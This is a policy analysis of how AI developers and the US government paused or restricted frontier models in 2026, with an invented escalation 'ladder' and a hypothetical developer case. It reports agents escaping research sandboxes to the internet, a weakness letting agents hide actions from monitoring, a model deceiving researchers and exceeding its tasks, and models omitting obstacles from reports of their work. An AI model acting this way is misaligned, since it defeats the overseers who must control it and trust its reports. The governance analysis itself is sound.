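Withdrawing a model becomes harder as more people depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses could build products on either. Anthropic says Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. A developer can limit the disruption if it arranges, before an emergency, for customers to fall back on an older model.

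None of these restrictions can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. Sam Altman gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in July 2025, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model and remove its safeguards. A ladder would therefore have to treat releasing weights as a separate decision, with stricter tests than those for release through the developer's own servers.

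Open models can also weaken the safeguards on closed ones. In another hypothetical case from *Deployment corrections*, people use a leaked model to devise attacks on a competitor's filters, and the competitor has to shut down a model that had been safe for six months. A regulator would need to retest existing safeguards after the release of a powerful open model.

### What developers and the US government restricted in 2026

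The restrictions of 2026 differed most in how they ended.

| Restriction | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | Foreign nationals under the order, all customers in practice | 12 June to 1 July, with partial access to Mythos 5 from late June | None published in advance |
| OpenAI's summer pause | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for a large run | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
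| OpenAI's limits on Astra | Possible Critical ability in cybersecurity | Astra work outside the most secure systems | From 7 August, ending at different times for different work | Each kind of work meets the new standard |
| Anthropic's evaluation pause | Break-ins during outside tests | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Over by 31 August | Outside testers accept new rules |
| Anthropic's training pause | The same break-ins | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | New monitoring, or a manual review |
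| OpenAI's autumn pause | An agent bypassed the internet block | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs after agents tried to break out |
| OpenAI's shelved release | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permitted scope | Public release | Permanent, but a successor came out on 17 November | None published |

The June suspension was the only one a government imposed. Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) adds that the government reportedly also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

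The government lifted the order in stages. In late June it let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again, after two weeks of daily talks. Fable 5 followed on 1 July. According to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic znovu zpřístupnil Fable a Mythos*, Anthropic added a safeguard that it says blocks 99 percent of attempts to use the reported method. It also agreed to give officials early access to future models that might affect national security.

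It is unclear how much danger the suspension removed. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws, and those models stayed available. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, though it admitted that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

OpenAI's summer restrictions were more gradual. Right after OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack, it stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August after adding controls,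 according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*.

The limits on Astra were based only on suspicion and began 25 days before OpenAI confirmed the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the suspicion to internal tests and experts' assessments.

The autumn pause was broader but lasted only 11 days. OpenAI had tasked teams of agents with breaking out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as admitting that the agents found unknown flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before restarting training.

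OpenAI alone decided that the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but by late October they had not verified the fixes.

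The shelved release ended the least clearly. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model fell short at staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done.

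Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be better than GPT-6.1, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without a published standard.

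Anthropic set a clearer condition in an earlier episode. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as rewarding cheating. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it again. But the company found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

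### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented. A model's score is the share of a standard set of cyberattack tasks it completes when outsiders test it without its safeguards. In this example, a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 60 percent.

| Rung | Trigger (any one is enough) | Mandatory step | Discretionary step | Exit condition |
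|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | Score of 20% or more | Outside tests at fixed points in training; reports of any security breach within four business days of discovery | Extra tests; examiners on site | The developer retires the model |
| 2. Protect | Score of 40% or more; or another jump as large as the last would reach 60%; or an agent breaches a security boundary | Strict security, live monitoring, and access only for verified users | Limits on tools or internal use | The limit on users ends after three months without a serious breach; security and monitoring stay |
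| 3. Contain | Score of 60% or more without proven safeguards; or a breach that the developer fails to report on time | No release; internal use only for isolated safety work; no further training of this model or any larger one | Tests of rivals' similar models | 3,000 outside attempts to get dangerous help all fail, and the regulator agrees in writing; the model moves to rung 2 |
| 4. Stop | An agent attacks an outside system; or a model causes serious harm; or the developer breaks a rung 3 restriction | Withdrawal of the model; suspension of all frontier training except isolated safety work | Outside control of the stored model | An independent review finds the cause and confirms the repair; work restarts in stages |

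Each rung includes the mandatory measures of the rungs below it. A doubtful result counts as positive until further tests settle it, as it did for Astra.

A dangerous model can leave rung 3 without becoming less capable if its developer proves that the safeguards work. It would then stay on rung 2, with monitoring, for as long as it was in use.

The ladder includes breaches as triggers because tests can miss bad behaviour. Anthropic has acknowledged that its incidents revealed more severe misalignment than its pre-release checks had indicated. To avoid punishing developers that look hard for breaches, the ladder treats a breach more severely if the developer fails to report it.

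If the ladder had applied in 2026, OpenAI would have been on rung 4 after the Hugging Face attack and would have had to suspend more of its training than it did. The September bypass would have required only rung 2, which is less strict than OpenAI's actual response. The doubts about Astra would have put it on rung 3, at least if its safeguards were unproven at the time.

The 3,000 attempts is the hardest number to choose. If all of them fail, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 0.1 percent. But Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model's safeguards perfect, and warned in June that recalling models over narrow flaws would essentially halt new releases across the industry. If the test allowed one success, it would need about 4,700 attempts to give the same assurance. Testers would also have to agree on what counts as dangerous help,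 or a trivial answer could keep a model on rung 3 for months.

### A developer that skips a rung

Northlake is an invented developer. Its first model scored 10 percent and its second scored 25 percent, which put it on rung 1. Another jump of 15 points would take the next model only to 40 percent, so the second model did not trigger rung 2. But the third model scores 65 percent halfway through training.

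| Day | What happens | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Northlake gets the result, saves a copy of the model and stops training it | 3 |
| 28 | Northlake finishes the strict security that rung 2 also requires | 3 |
| 42 | Outsiders have made 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help, and four have succeeded | 3 |
| 63 | Northlake finishes repairing the safeguards | 3 |
| 84 | Another 3,000 attempts have all failed, the regulator agrees, and training resumes | 2 |

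The model skips rung 2, the way many failing banks skipped a capital category. This does little harm here, because Northlake tested the model during training and the rung 3 restrictions applied immediately. If Northlake had tested only after release, its customers would already have had the model.

The hold delays Northlake by 12 weeks, though the saved copy lets it continue from where it stopped. It spends the first 4 weeks building security that it could have built earlier, in which case it would have resumed after 8 weeks. If the length of tasks that rivals' models can complete doubles every 122 days, that length would grow by a factor of 1.4 during an 8-week hold and 1.6 during a 12-week hold. A developer that expects such growth has a good reason to build security before its models need it.

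Northlake can use its chips to train smaller models in the meantime. This could become a loophole if better methods made a smaller model just as dangerous, so each would need the same tests during training. The third model would also need new tests when its training ends, because safeguards that held for the half-trained version might fail for a more capable one.

### Safety work, rivals and exemptions

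Restrictions can get in the way of the safety work needed to lift them. Anthropic's evaluation pause temporarily stopped outsiders from measuring the cyber abilities of its unreleased models. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so any safety researchers among them would have lost access. OpenAI reduced the problem in August by moving safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first. Its autumn repairs depended on letting agents attack those systems, which a complete ban on running the models would have prevented.

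The illustrative ladder therefore exempts safety work on isolated systems at rungs 3 and 4. A developer could label almost any research as safety work, so inspectors should look first at where the work runs. They can more easily check whether a system is cut off from the internet and the company's other networks than judge a researcher's purpose. A cap on computing power would stop a developer from completing a large training run under the exemption.

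The objection that rivals would gain ground is stronger. Northlake could lose customers during its 12 weeks, and if they moved to an equally dangerous model, the public would gain little. Testing all similar models at about the same time would help, which is why the ladder lets the regulator extend tests to rivals. If several failed, they would stop together, much as under coordinated pausing, but that could produce the kind of backlash India faced when it restricted half of its state-owned banks at once. Foreign developers could also continue, because no domestic law would stop them.

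The largest companies seem able to withstand short pauses. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and canceled a release, yet by mid-November it had a new flagship model and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A smaller developer with one important model might not survive a 12-week hold. That would be a reason to offer it faster testing, but hardly to let it release a dangerous model.

Pressure for exemptions would come from customers as well as developers. In June, the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for selected institutions, including major corporations and government agencies. Organizations that defend critical infrastructure have a good case for early access to a model that finds security flaws. But the commerce secretary apparently chose the institutions in private talks, so a well-connected company might have done better than one with a greater need.

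A regulator could instead publish the criteria and approve users before any emergency, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for safety-critical customers. Each exemption should have an expiry date and written reasons, as bank supervisors must give when they delay closing a bank. Even well-chosen users carry some risk. In the leaked-model case, the company cuts them off too because it expects attackers to break into their accounts.
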